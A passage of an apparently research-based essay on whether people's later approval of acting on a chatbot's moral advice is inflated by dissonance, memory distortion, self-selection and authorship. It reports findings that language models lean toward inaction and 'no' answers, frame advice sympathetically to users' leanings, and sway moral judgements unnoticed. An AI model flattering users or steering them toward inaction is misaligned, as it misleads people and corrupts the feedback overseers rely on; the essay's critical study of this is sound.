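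The effect did not appear when people rejected a poor suggestion, or when the advice agreed with their own judgement. Suppose the nurse thought she should talk to her colleague first, and reported him only because the chatbot said so. If reporting turned out to be a mistake, she would have a vivid alternative in mind and would probably blame herself. Her approval at six months would be informative because she could have regretted the decision. If she had already leaned towards reporting, she would not have rejected her own judgement, and she might regret a bad decision less. Her approval would then be less informative.

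The inference is limited because participants knew which lottery was better and learned the result almost at once, while the nurse may never find out what would have happened if she had spoken to her colleague. Self-blame may also give her a motive to misremember, as it seems to have for Carlson's participants. Her regret could therefore be strongest in the first month and her memory most distorted by the sixth.

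Whether the adviser is a person or a machine seems to matter less. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska gave 212 people three hypothetical cases about buying plane tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. In each case, the character followed or rejected advice from an AI algorithm or a human expert, and the outcome was bad.

Average regret was almost identical for the two kinds of adviser. When the character had followed the advice, it was 4.10 out of 5 for the algorithm and 3.96 for the expert, a difference that chance could easily explain. But participants were less willing overall to use the algorithm's advice again (2.71, against 3.00 for the expert's). Anger at an adviser evidently doesn't always go with regret about the decision, so a person who would not consult a chatbot again might still endorse what she did, and a person who regrets what she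 did might still consult one again.

The largest difference was between following and rejecting the advice. Willingness to use the same adviser again averaged 1.95 after the character had followed the advice and 3.75 after the character had rejected it. But the advice was always wrong when the character followed it and always right when the character rejected it, so the researchers could not separate the effect of following advice from the effect of its accuracy. Their measure of regret was also poor, because answers to its two questions agreed only weakly, which would tend to hide real differences. The algorithm predicted prices and, unlike a chatbot, did not discuss the decision or give reasons.

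### Advice to do nothing

The difference between regretting actions and regretting inactions matters more if chatbots favour one over the other, and there is evidence that some have favoured inaction. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) and to a representative US sample of 285 people. In the moral dilemmas, which included whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the participants did, even where acting would have helped more people.

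Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". A nurse might be told no whether she asked "should I report him?" or "should I let this go?" The people in the experiments showed no such tendency. Both biases appeared again when the researchers used everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, where the stakes were closer to those in ordinary requests for advice.

Their last study points to a likely cause. One version of Llama showed neither bias strongly before the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, but showed both after it. That training relies partly on people's ratings of answers, and those ratings may have rewarded caution. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maier said the researchers had not examined whether the biased advice sways the people who receive it.

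If AI moral advice favors inaction, regret over following it may come too late for an early survey to detect. This is an inference, since the studies of regret did not involve chatbots. It relies partly on Gilovich and Medvec's claim that regrets of inaction grow with time, which has only modest support. Levitt's results suggest that some dissatisfaction with staying put may appear within six months.

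Regret can also be delayed for a simpler reason than changing emotions, which is that the consequences of a decision can take time to appear. If the nurse reports her colleague, he may stop speaking to her the next day. If she says nothing, her silence may lead to another patient's overdose a year later, and until then she has nothing to regret. A survey in the first month would pick up the harm from reporting but miss the harm from silence, so advice to do nothing would look better than it was.

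Asking the same people again after a year or two would help, particularly if the developer compared those its chatbot advised to act with those it advised to wait. But people who did nothing may barely remember making a decision, and they would have little reason to answer.

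## Whether people feel that an AI-advised decision is their own

Most people in the choice experiments chose for themselves, whereas the nurse chose after a chatbot had told her what to do. This difference could matter a great deal because the effects of a choice on values and memory seem to depend on perceived authorship, a person's belief that a decision was her own, whoever or whatever suggested it. Those effects may be weak if the nurse thinks she merely carried out the chatbot's decision to report, but if she thinks the decision was hers, they may be as strong as if she had never asked anyone.

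### Choices made by a computer

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, compared choices that people believed they had made with choices that a computer made for them. Twenty-one people rated 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 by how happy they would be to holiday there the next year. The researchers then told participants that pairs of destination names would flash on a screen too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. To make this believable, they showed each person an article on subliminal decisions from their own laboratory.

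The screen flashed only strings of symbols. After each button press, it displayed two real destinations, with a star above the one the participant had supposedly picked. Participants did not know what they were choosing between, so the design avoids the artefact that arises when choices reveal preferences people already had.

When people rated the destinations again, they gave higher ratings than before to the places they thought they had chosen. Their ratings of the supposedly rejected places did not change, the reverse of what Coppin found for smells. The rise was statistically reliable but less than an eighth of a point on the six-point scale.

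For another 19 people, a computer picked one destination from each pair while both names were visible. They pressed a button to show which one it had picked, so they made the same movement as the first group. Their ratings did not change reliably, and ratings of the computer's picks fell slightly if anything. The researchers worried that the symbol strings, which often stand in for swear words, had given the blind choices extra emotional force, so they repeated the task with 20 more people and added the strings. Again the ratings did not change.

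An analysis of all 60 people together indicated that ratings shifted only when people believed they had made the choice themselves. But the groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a slight effect of the computer's picks. Sharot and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment by Egan, Bloom and Santos, in which children and capuchin monkeys changed their preferences after blind choices but not after an experimenter chose for them.

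*A common mechanism underlying choices influence on preference and memory* (2020) describes a similar difference in a learning task. People came to like the cues they selected often if they had been free to choose, and to like them less if the selection had been fixed. They also remembered items better when they had chosen freely, both immediately and a day later. People whose memory benefited most from choosing tended to show the largest changes in preference, but only when the researchers tested memory after a day.

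Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that the computer's picks will have no effect, because a person has no need to justify a choice she didn't make and can't infer her own tastes from it.

The computer picked holidays at random and nobody presented it as an adviser, whereas the nurse described her problem to a chatbot, received advice on it, and then had to file the report herself. The holiday choices were all hypothetical, and Sharot and colleagues accept that decisions with real consequences might give different results.

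### Memory for options that somebody else picked

The researchers who ran the roommate experiments made the same comparison for memory. They had 47 students choose between two houses, two roommates and two cars. Another 47 read the same descriptions but were told which option in each pair they had been given, for example that their new employer had assigned them the white wooden house. About 45 minutes later, both groups matched each feature on a list to the option it described.

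The average asymmetry score, which is positive when memory favours the option a person ended up with, was 0.10 for the choosers and −0.07 for the others. The difference between the groups was reliable, although the choosers' bias was small and only just distinguishable from zero. Students who had been given an option made a different systematic error. If a feature felt familiar, they tended to attribute it to their own option, and if it felt only vaguely familiar, they tended to attribute it to the other one. As a result, they credited their own option with more than its share of faults.

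These scores include only students who correctly identified their options. Two of the 49 original choosers failed this check, compared with 18 of the 65 who had been given their options. People evidently forget options they were given more easily than options they chose. The nurse is unlikely to forget that she filed a report, but she could forget how much of the decision came from the chatbot.

Unlike people who chose their option, people who received one at random have no reason to guess that the good points belonged to it. If this explains the difference between the two groups, people should also misremember in favour of an option that someone else picked, as long as they think it was picked well.

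In *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel (2006) compared participants who chose an option freely with others who believed they had received one at random, or that someone had selected one in their best interest based on their personality profile. Participants' memories favoured their option if they had chosen it or believed it was selected in their best interest, but not if they believed it was random. In a version Benney and Henkel reported in 2002, a computer had supposedly used a personality test to match participants with options, which were really assigned at random. Those participants' memories favoured their options as much as the free choosers' did.

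So choice-supportive misremembering doesn't require people to see the choice as their own. Benney and Henkel's experiment is also closer to AI advice than Sharot's, because a chatbot that has read the nurse's account of her ward and colleague may seem to have worked out what is best in her case. She might then misremember in favour of reporting even if she regards the decision as the chatbot's. But Benney and Henkel's participants were receiving something that was supposed to suit them, while the nurse wanted to know what she owed to other people. The experiment measured memory, so it doesn't show whether people come to value an option more when a trusted adviser picks it.

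### Mistaken beliefs about having chosen

Believing one made a choice seems to matter more than having made it. In the first of two experiments in *Memory attributions for choices* (Henkel and Mather, 2007), 80 students chose between pairs of roommates, internships, apartments, cars and dating partners, then took a surprise memory test two days later. Fifty of them misremembered at least one choice, and their memories of those pairs favoured the option they wrongly thought they had chosen. The average asymmetry score was 0.56 for misremembered choices and 0.28 for correctly remembered ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

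This result could also have a less interesting explanation. Someone who vividly remembers an apartment's faults may conclude that she turned it down, and then attribute other faults to it as well. Her memory would then have caused her mistaken belief about the choice, rather than the belief biasing her memory.

To rule this out, Henkel and Mather planted the mistakes themselves. A week after 61 students had made their choices, the researchers gave them memory tests with one option in each pair already circled, and said it was the one the student had picked. They had circled the rejected option in two of the four pairs analysed. Forty-eight students expressed no doubts and gave reasons for choices they had never made. Their average asymmetry score, measured in favour of the circled option, was 0.50 when the circle was wrong and 0.47 when it was right.

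The students also reported clearer memories of features that fitted the supposed choice than of features that did not, even when the features had appeared in neither description. By contrast, Carlson's participants were less confident when their errors were larger. If the nurse vividly remembers a good reason for reporting, that may not be evidence that she had that reason at the time.

In photograph experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people came to prefer options they wrongly believed they had chosen. Forty people picked the more attractive of two faces, and for some pairs the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had turned down. They then explained why they had chosen it. They noticed at most a third of the swaps. When they later chose again, they picked their original choice in 93 per cent of the untouched pairs but only 57 per cent of the swapped ones,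 and in 44 per cent of the pairs where they hadn't noticed the swap.

A second experiment tested whether people came to like the rejected face just by looking at it for longer. The researchers handed some people the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it, and these people stuck with their original choice 78 per cent of the time. Those who were deceived did so about 62 per cent of the time, a difference that was only just significant. Johansson and colleagues conclude that people's preferences changed because they believed they had chosen the face, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of that belief from the effect of explaining the choice, since their participants did both. The nurse would probably do both too, because a colleague or manager is likely to ask her why she reported the error.

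The same trick works on moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated statements on topical issues, such as whether it is wrong to harbour immigrants whom the Swedish government has ordered to leave. A lightly glued slip of paper on the questionnaire let the researchers replace two statements with their opposites while leaving the ratings in place. Each person then read some of the answers aloud and explained them.

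Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Three independent raters agreed that 53 per cent had clearly argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The average undetected reversal moved a person's answer 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more of the changes than others did. Participants noticed a reversal more often when they had agreed or disagreed more strongly with the statement, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

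Some reversals changed only a word or two, such as "forbidden" to "permitted", so a few people may have misread the statement. Misreading would not explain the arguments they went on to give, which generally matched the altered answers in both direction and strength. Hall and colleagues told everyone about the trick at the end and did not test whether the new opinions lasted. Later experiments on political attitudes by Strandberg and colleagues suggest that some might have.

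The nurse knows that she consulted a chatbot, whereas participants in these experiments were misled about their own answers. The experiments are still relevant to her because they show that people can sincerely defend a moral position they did not arrive at, as long as they think it is theirs. In six months, she may also mistake the chatbot's reasons for her own, an ordinary failure of source monitoring. If she remembers thinking of "other wards need to know about this label" herself, the decision will feel more like hers than it did on the day. This is an inference, since the experiments did not plant false beliefs about where people got their reasons.

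### Decisions that people would rather not make

All these experiments suggest that feeling a decision was their own makes people think better of it. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, found a very different response to much more serious decisions. They analysed interviews with 19 parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. Nine were in the United States, where parents made this decision, and ten in France, where doctors made it. The researchers first contacted them two or three months after the death.

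The American parents commonly expressed guilt and blamed themselves, while the French parents never mentioned guilt. One American mother, Sharon, said, "What we had to do was right for Charlie but I felt against it." At another point she said she should not have done it. American parents rarely justified the decision by saying further treatment would have been futile, while French parents often defended the doctors' decision as a way to end their child's suffering.

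Botti and colleagues point out that dissonance theory predicts the opposite, because the people who chose should have been the ones to persuade themselves that the choice was right. They suggest that the American parents may have felt little dissonance because they had never wanted to choose. If so, people rationalise a decision less when they did not want to make it, even if they know that they made it.

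Nineteen interviews cannot establish this, and the two groups differed in other ways. French doctors gave parents less information about the alternatives, and American parents' medical teams changed more often. The two groups may also have trusted doctors to different degrees. American parents often had less choice than they thought, since doctors tended to offer withdrawing life support when a baby was already likely to die.

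To rule out culture and hospital organisation as explanations, the researchers also ran experiments in which students imagined being the parent of a very ill premature baby. In the first, 177 Cornell students each read one of three versions of the story, assigned at random. In one version the parent had to decide whether to withdraw treatment. In the other two the doctors decided to withdraw it, and they described the alternative in only one of these.

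According to Medical Xpress' *Tragic choices* (2009), the students who chose were more confident in the decision but felt worse about it than those who did not choose. In the last experiment, choosers felt better if the doctors had described withdrawal as "the only thing to do". The researchers thought the phrase let people distance themselves from the choice. The students were only imagining the decision, which is very different from making it.

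The students' confidence and their feelings moved in opposite directions. If choosing makes people both surer and unhappier, the nurse could sound satisfied with having followed the AI's advice when an interviewer asks about her confidence ("Were you right to report him?") and regretful when asked about her feelings ("How do you feel about it now?").

Advice can also make people feel better about a decision. Columbia Magazine's *Grave Decisions* reports Iyengar's finding that people tend to be more at peace with the outcome of a complicated decision, such as one about life support, when experts guide them through it. Good guidance may have led some of these people to better decisions. But if some of their peace comes from sharing the burden, a bad adviser's guidance would bring them that peace too. The nurse could then approve of her decision partly because it did not feel entirely like hers.

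### Where a chatbot's advice falls

Taking advice falls somewhere between choosing an option and being given one, because the adviser names an option but the person still has to take it. How much of the decision people attribute to themselves will depend partly on how much they think the advice affected them, which they seem to judge badly.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl published an early experiment on this question in 2023. Participants read an answer from ChatGPT and then judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. When ChatGPT advised sacrificing the one person, 63 per cent thought it right to push him. When it advised against this, 25 per cent did. The participants knew the advice came from a chatbot, and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

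In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran a follow-up to test whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). The final sample of 1,269 people, recruited online, read advice for or against the sacrifice. The advice came with or without an argument and was attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

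| Share who thought it right to push the stranger | Advice in favour | Advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice moved judgements by 43 points or more in every row, and the arguments made no detectable difference. Since the researchers assigned people to the versions at random, at least four in ten must have held a view that the opposite advice would have reversed. If many of them believed they would have reached the same view without the advice, as the 2023 result suggests, they would think of that view as their own.

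These figures may not generalise well. The researchers picked the bridge dilemma because advice had affected people's judgments of it unusually strongly in their earlier work. ChatGPT's answers date from December 2022, and by the time of the follow-up paper it reliably recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side. Participants also judged a stranger's imaginary dilemma within minutes of reading the advice, whereas the nurse knew her colleague and had longer to think.

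Krügel and colleagues also think that people rationalised the advice after taking it. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave it less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included an argument), but they rated it as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers suggest that people who had followed a chatbot needed a reason for doing so and, since they couldn't point to its authority, came to find its argument more plausible.

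The researchers argue that randomly assigning the advisers rules out the reverse explanation, that people followed the advice because they found it plausible. But people decided whether to follow the advice, so random assignment does not make the two groups of followers comparable. Some people may follow a moral adviser out of respect, without finding the advice especially convincing. Fewer would follow a chatbot for that reason, so a larger share of its followers would be people convinced by the advice itself. This would produce the same pattern without any rationalisation. Chen and Risen found the same problem in the free-choice paradigm.

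Across all participants, including those who rejected the advice, the average plausibility rating for advice with an argument was 3.95 for ChatGPT and 3.76 for the moral adviser. This gap is smaller than the one among followers alone, but both explanations predict that, so it does not show which is correct.

In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, unlike this one, giving reasons made the supposed AI more influential and left participants more satisfied with their own answers. Because they were satisfied with their answers and not with the AI, this is some sign that people adopt reasoned advice as their own view, though only on the day of the experiment.

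Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any advice on a moral dilemma, with or without reasons, because it gives them an easy way out of a painful choice. If so, people who consult a chatbot may want to hand over part of the responsibility. But the experiment did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The researchers inferred the motive from the finding that advice worked as well without reasons as with them. People might also follow unexplained advice because they assume there are good reasons behind it.

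Asking for advice may not help people share responsibility for a decision. In Woolley and Sah's studies, people who followed bad advice against their better judgement blamed themselves more than people who had chosen alone. The nurse might consult the chatbot to share responsibility and still feel afterwards that the decision was hers alone. However, the advisers in those studies recommended a plainly worse lottery. Good moral advice is harder to recognise, so people may find it easier to share the blame for following bad moral advice.

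A person's sense of authorship could also change with the outcome. The nurse may remember reporting the error as her own idea if the ward adopts safer labels, but remember that the chatbot told her to do it if the colleague has a breakdown. None of these experiments tests this directly, but in Henkel and Mather's second experiment, students' memories depended on what they believed about their choice when they were tested, a week after making it. The nurse's memory may likewise depend on what she believes about her choice at six months.

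### When each effect should be strong or weak

The nurse could have used the chatbot in several ways, and each should affect her later judgement differently. None of these experiments followed people who acted on a chatbot's moral advice, so every entry in the table is an inference.

| How the nurse came to report | Does the decision feel like hers? | Effect on how she values and remembers reporting | Guilt or regret if it goes badly |
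|---|---|---|---|
| She asked only for points to consider, then decided | Yes | About as strong as after an unaided choice | Strong |
| The chatbot agreed with her leaning | Yes | About as strong, on top of the view she already held | Weaker |
| The chatbot changed her mind and she underestimates its influence | Yes | About as strong as after an unaided choice | Unclear |
| She followed it against her better judgement | Perhaps not on the day, but more so after a bad result | Unclear, though guilt may distort her memory | Strong |
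| She could not face deciding and left it to the chatbot | Only partly | Little change in value; her memory may still favour reporting if she trusts the chatbot | Weak |

The evidence is best for the difference between the top and bottom rows, because Sharot's experiments and the study of assigned options both compared choosing with not choosing. But those studies concerned holidays, houses and cars, and the effects in people who did choose were small. The entries for guilt are based on the life-support interviews and Woolley and Sah's lotteries, which differ greatly in seriousness.

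The third row is probably the most troublesome for a developer. If the chatbot changed a nurse's mind without her fully realising it, she would say the decision was her own, so asking her about that would not reveal the chatbot's influence. An interviewer could learn more by asking her, preferably on the same day, what she had intended to do before she opened the chat. The transcript may help if she mentioned a leaning in her first message.

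The chatbot's wording may also affect which row applies. A closing line such as "only you can decide this" might strengthen her sense of authorship even if she followed the recommendation exactly. "There is really only one thing you can do" might weaken that sense and spare her some guilt, as the doctors' similar phrase did for the students. Either effect could raise her later approval.

A developer could test this by randomly varying the closing line while keeping the recommendation the same, then asking people months later whether they had done the right thing and whose decision it had been. Any difference in approval between the groups would come from the wording. The test would need to include everyone who received the advice, because the wording could also change how many people follow it, and comparing only those who did would bring back the self-selection problem.

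## How far endorsement of AI moral advice is inflated

No study found so far measures how much acting on an AI's moral advice raises people's later approval of what they did. A new search found only related studies. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days, but asked only whether they regretted what they had told the chatbot. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) examines regret about relying on an AI instead of a human expert, using a fictional story about a new employee. Expressions of regret were more common after the AI was chosen, but no participant faced the consequences of a real decision.

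Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied something closer to a real moral decision. Participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. People can evidently think highly of an adviser that has no detectable effect on what they do. Someone who would have given the same amount anyway will probably stand by her donation later, but that isn't evidence that the chatbot helped her decide.

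### Approval among people who followed the advice

Much of the approval for a chatbot's advice can come from people who already agreed with it. Suppose a chatbot recommends option A to 100 people who face the same dilemma, 50 of whom lean towards A and 50 towards B. The advice is followed by 45 of those who lean towards A and 20 of those who lean towards B. Months later, a researcher asks these 65 people whether A was the right thing to do.

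Suppose an AI advises 100 people to do A, and half of them already think A is right. If 45 of that half and 20 of the others follow the advice, and nobody changes their mind, 69 per cent of followers will approve of it. That is 19 points higher than the share of the whole group who thought A was right. The difference comes entirely from self-selection, because people who already favoured A were more likely to follow the advice.

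If 6 of the 20 come to approve of A after acting on it, through dissonance, altered memories or fading regret, approval rises to 51 out of 65, or 78 per cent. Of the 28 points by which approval now exceeds a half, 9 come from the effects of deciding. The other 19 come from self-selection, because people who already favoured A were more likely to follow the advice. If the chatbot had recommended B instead, the same arithmetic would have given the same approval rates for B.

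How much evidence endorsement still provides depends on whether people's leanings were any guide to the right answer. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence by dividing the probability of endorsement if the advice was good by its probability if the advice was bad. A ratio of 1 means endorsement is no evidence either way. In the example so far, half the people lean towards A whether or not A is the better option, so 69 per cent of followers approve in both cases and the ratio is 1.

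Suppose instead that 60 people in 100 lean towards A when it is the better option and 40 do when it is the worse one. With the same rates of following, 77 per cent of followers approve after good advice and 60 per cent after bad, a ratio of about 1.3. Asking all 100 people which way they leaned before they opened the chat would have given a ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In this example, the followers' approval is weaker evidence than the opinions people held before they received any advice.

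Real chatbots probably make the self-selection worse by adapting their advice to the person. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants had 10,000 interactions with an AI, covering 30 decision problems of the kind economists study. Participants stated their leaning before they consulted the model, and the model framed its advice to be disproportionately sympathetic to that leaning. If a chatbot always recommended what people already favoured, nearly all its followers would approve, however poor its advice was.

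The effect on people's decisions was milder than this suggests. Consulting the model made decisions less polarised in 10 of the 30 problems and more polarised in only one. The researchers used a lenient threshold to count the ten, but chance alone would produce about three. Even sympathetic advice seems to have drawn some people away from their first inclination, though these problems were not moral dilemmas.

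There is also some evidence that people don't simply look for an adviser who agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people considered everyday moral dilemmas and chose which of three AI advisers to ask. Forty per cent of their choices went to an adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other decision, 31 per cent to one that shared both their reasons and their decision, and 29 per cent to one that shared only their decision. People choosing at random would have picked the dissenting adviser a third of the time, so the preference for disagreement was modest. Asking a dissenting adviser is also much easier than following its advice.

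Self-selection affects how people experience AI help as well as whether they take it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers recorded whether people wanted emotional support from an AI or a human, and sometimes gave them the one they hadn't chosen. People rated the AI's support above human support only if they had wanted the AI and got it. A survey of people who use chatbots by choice would therefore show higher ratings than chatbots would get from people in general. According to the paper's title, receiving AI support also shifted people's later preferences even when they hadn't chosen it, so self-selection and real changes in preference can occur together.

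Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and others in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. This is reassuring about how people act, but it could make their later approval more misleading. Suppose the chatbot justifies A so poorly that only 5 of the 50 people leaning towards B follow its advice, instead of 20, while the 45 who already favoured A follow it as before. If only those 45 approve afterwards, the approval rate among followers is 90 per cent (45 of 50), compared with 69 per cent (45 of 65) for the well-justified advice. The rate is higher because 15 doubters who might have complained never acted on the advice.

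### What one endorsement is worth

The same method works for the effect of the decision itself. Suppose first that deciding has no effect on anyone's opinion. In this invented example, 80 per cent of people who follow good moral advice later endorse what they did, compared with 31 per cent of those who follow bad advice. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 31, or about 2.6. If the nurse's advice was as likely to be good as bad before anyone asked her, her endorsement makes the odds 2.6 to 1 that it was good, a probability of 72 per cent.

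To add the effect of deciding, we can assume that approval follows a bell curve and that people say "I was right" when their approval is above a certain threshold. If 80 per cent of people say so, average approval is 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold. If 31 per cent do, it is 0.50 below. Raising everyone's approval by 0.4 standard deviations, the corrected effect in the free-choice experiments, moves these averages to 1.24 above and 0.10 below. The shares who would say "I was right" then rise to 89 per cent and 46 per cent.

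The push toward endorsement adds 9 people in every hundred to those who endorse good advice, because most would have endorsed it anyway. It adds 15 after bad advice, because more people were just short of endorsing it. This brings the two endorsement rates closer together, so the nurse's endorsement now raises the probability that the advice she received was good to only 66 per cent.

| Shift in approval caused by deciding | Endorse after good advice | Endorse after bad advice | Likelihood ratio | Probability the advice was good, starting from even odds |
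|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 31% | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.4 standard deviations for everyone | 89% | 46% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.2 after good advice, 0.8 after bad | 85% | 62% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 0.8 after good advice, 0.2 after bad | 95% | 38% | 2.5 | 71% |

The last two rows let the shift depend on the advice. Bad advice could bring the larger shift because people who follow it have more to justify. Consistent with this, Carlson's participants misremembered their generosity mainly when they had fallen short of their own standards. If bad advice does bring the larger shift, the ratio drops to 1.4, and endorsement is barely better than a guess. A shift that was the same for everyone would have to be about one standard deviation to lower the ratio as much.

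Lee and Daunizeau's deliberation account suggests the reverse. They found larger shifts after more confident choices, and people may feel more confident when the advice they follow is good. If so, endorsement would keep almost all of its value as evidence that the advice was good. For the nurse, which pattern is right matters more than the average size of the shift, but nobody has tested this for moral decisions.

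The figure of 0.4 fits moral verdicts only loosely. In the free-choice studies, it measures how much further apart people's ratings of two options moved, relative to how much that movement varied between people. In the table, it measures how far a moral verdict moves, relative to how much verdicts vary, and the two may not be similar. Most of the free-choice studies also took the second rating in the same visit as the first, and *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* calls the effect small.

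*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* cites mixed evidence on how long preference changes last. One recent study found changes only for choices that people remembered, but the nurse will certainly remember filing a report, so this condition would not protect her from the effect. The article also mentions supermarket shoppers whose purchases reinforced themselves over several months, but shoppers choose the same brand repeatedly, whereas the nurse reported her colleague once. It treats effects over such periods as a possibility for further work to examine.

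Self-selection would also lower the starting point. If 77 per cent of followers approve after good advice and 60 per cent after bad, as in the earlier example, a uniform shift of 0.4 standard deviations raises these figures to 87 and 74 per cent. The ratio between them falls from 1.3 to 1.2, and one person's endorsement raises the probability that the advice was good from 50 per cent to only 54.

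A uniform shift towards endorsement makes a failure to endorse stronger evidence that the advice was bad. Without the shift, 69 per cent of those who followed bad advice fail to endorse their decision, against 20 per cent of those who followed good advice, a ratio of about 3.5. With a shift of 0.4 for everyone, the figures are 54 and 11 per cent and the ratio is about 5.0. If the nurse says she was wrong despite the push towards saying she was right, the probability that the advice was bad is 83 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without the shift.

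A developer could therefore learn more from the few users who regret following its AI's advice than from the many who don't. This advantage shrinks if bad advice brings a much larger shift than good advice. In the table's third row, the ratio for failing to endorse is 2.6, because many people who would otherwise have rejected bad advice have come to endorse it. That is still stronger evidence than an endorsement, which has a ratio of 1.4.

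### What people report after acting on an AI's advice

The best field evidence on people who act on a chatbot's personal advice is a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people from the UK population. Most chose a health, career or relationship problem of their own and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions, such as whether it received the person's details. A randomly assigned control group chatted about hobbies and interests instead. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and how they were doing. About 95 per cent replied.

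Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also offered suggestions. Even among those whose problem was very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice. If people treat moral advice the same way, a large majority of those who ask for it will act on it.

The trial shows how misleading it can be to survey people who followed advice. At the follow-up, people who had followed the advice showed greater gains in well-being than people who had not, and they rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale of whether it had made them feel better. A developer who saw only these results might conclude that the advice had worked.

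But the gap between followers and everyone else was just as large in the hobby group, and its followers' gains in well-being were if anything larger. When the researchers compared the groups as assigned, regardless of who followed the advice, the people who had received personal advice were slightly worse off immediately after the conversation and no better off at the follow-up.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to change something in their lives were more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better afterwards. Some may also have reported both because they thought the researchers expected it. Another weakness is that people rated, on a five-point scale, whether "the advice you followed" had made them feel better, so those who had followed none could hardly give a high rating.

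Some people who followed the advice had not already been planning to do what it recommended. People who found the advice surprising were more likely to follow it, though the researchers didn't vary how surprising it was, so they can't say that surprise was the cause. Some of the followers may resemble the 20 people in the earlier example who leaned towards B. Their later approval would be the most informative, but the researchers did not ask them whether they had done the right thing.

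The trial also could not have estimated the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the share of people who endorse bad advice, because it had no group that received bad advice. An automatic filter screened the chatbot's messages and replaced any that seemed harmful, about one in a thousand.

By contrast, Sharma and colleagues' study of real Claude conversations includes people who took bad advice, but the researchers did not randomly assign them to it and could not contact them later. The category most relevant to the nurse is "value judgement distortion", in which a person adopts a moral judgement from the AI that does not fit her own values. About 1 in 2,100 conversations carried a severe risk of this. In conversations with at least a moderate risk, users almost always asked outright for a moral verdict and seldom disputed the answer.

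In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no demonstrable case of such a distortion. They warn that this is not reassuring, because they could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user who was persuaded by the chatbot, acted on its advice and came to terms with the act would endorse the judgement as her own and leave no sign. One would therefore expect to find no cases whether the chatbot's moral verdicts never misled anyone or everyone they misled later approved.

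Some of the rated conversations were such cases. Their ratings were low, but signs of regret helped to identify these cases, so the ratings have the same flaw as those of regretted actions. The above-average ratings from users who had adopted a false belief are more informative. If these could be taken as endorsements, the likelihood ratio for this group would be below 1, meaning that users were slightly more likely to approve when something had gone wrong.

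User ratings are limited evidence of how far endorsement is inflated, because people rate only conversations that strike them as unusually good or bad, and the data probably over-represent both extremes, according to Anthropic's summary. The researchers also could not know how the same users would have rated a better answer. Anthropic suggests user interviews, studies that follow people across several conversations, and randomised trials as next steps.

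Inflated approval would do more harm if developers used it to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that developers use in training to score answers according to human preferences. They wrote 360 prompts meant to get Claude to take over a person's judgement, and had the scoring model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This did not change the share of answers that took over the person's judgement much, so the scoring model did not strongly reward such answers or discourage them. Its scores reflected people's opinions of answers on the day, and nobody has reported the same test with a model trained on people's verdicts months later.

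### Moral opinions that change without a decision

When someone acts on a chatbot's advice and then approves of it much more, acting on it may not be the cause. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) changed people's moral ratings with no decision involved. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a judge taking a case in which the defendant was his friend, and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler.

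After rating each act, the participant spoke with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued against her rating, pushing for leniency if she had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if below 5. For the other four, a different chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs. She rated each act again after the conversation, and 47 participants rated them all once more 14 to 16 days later.

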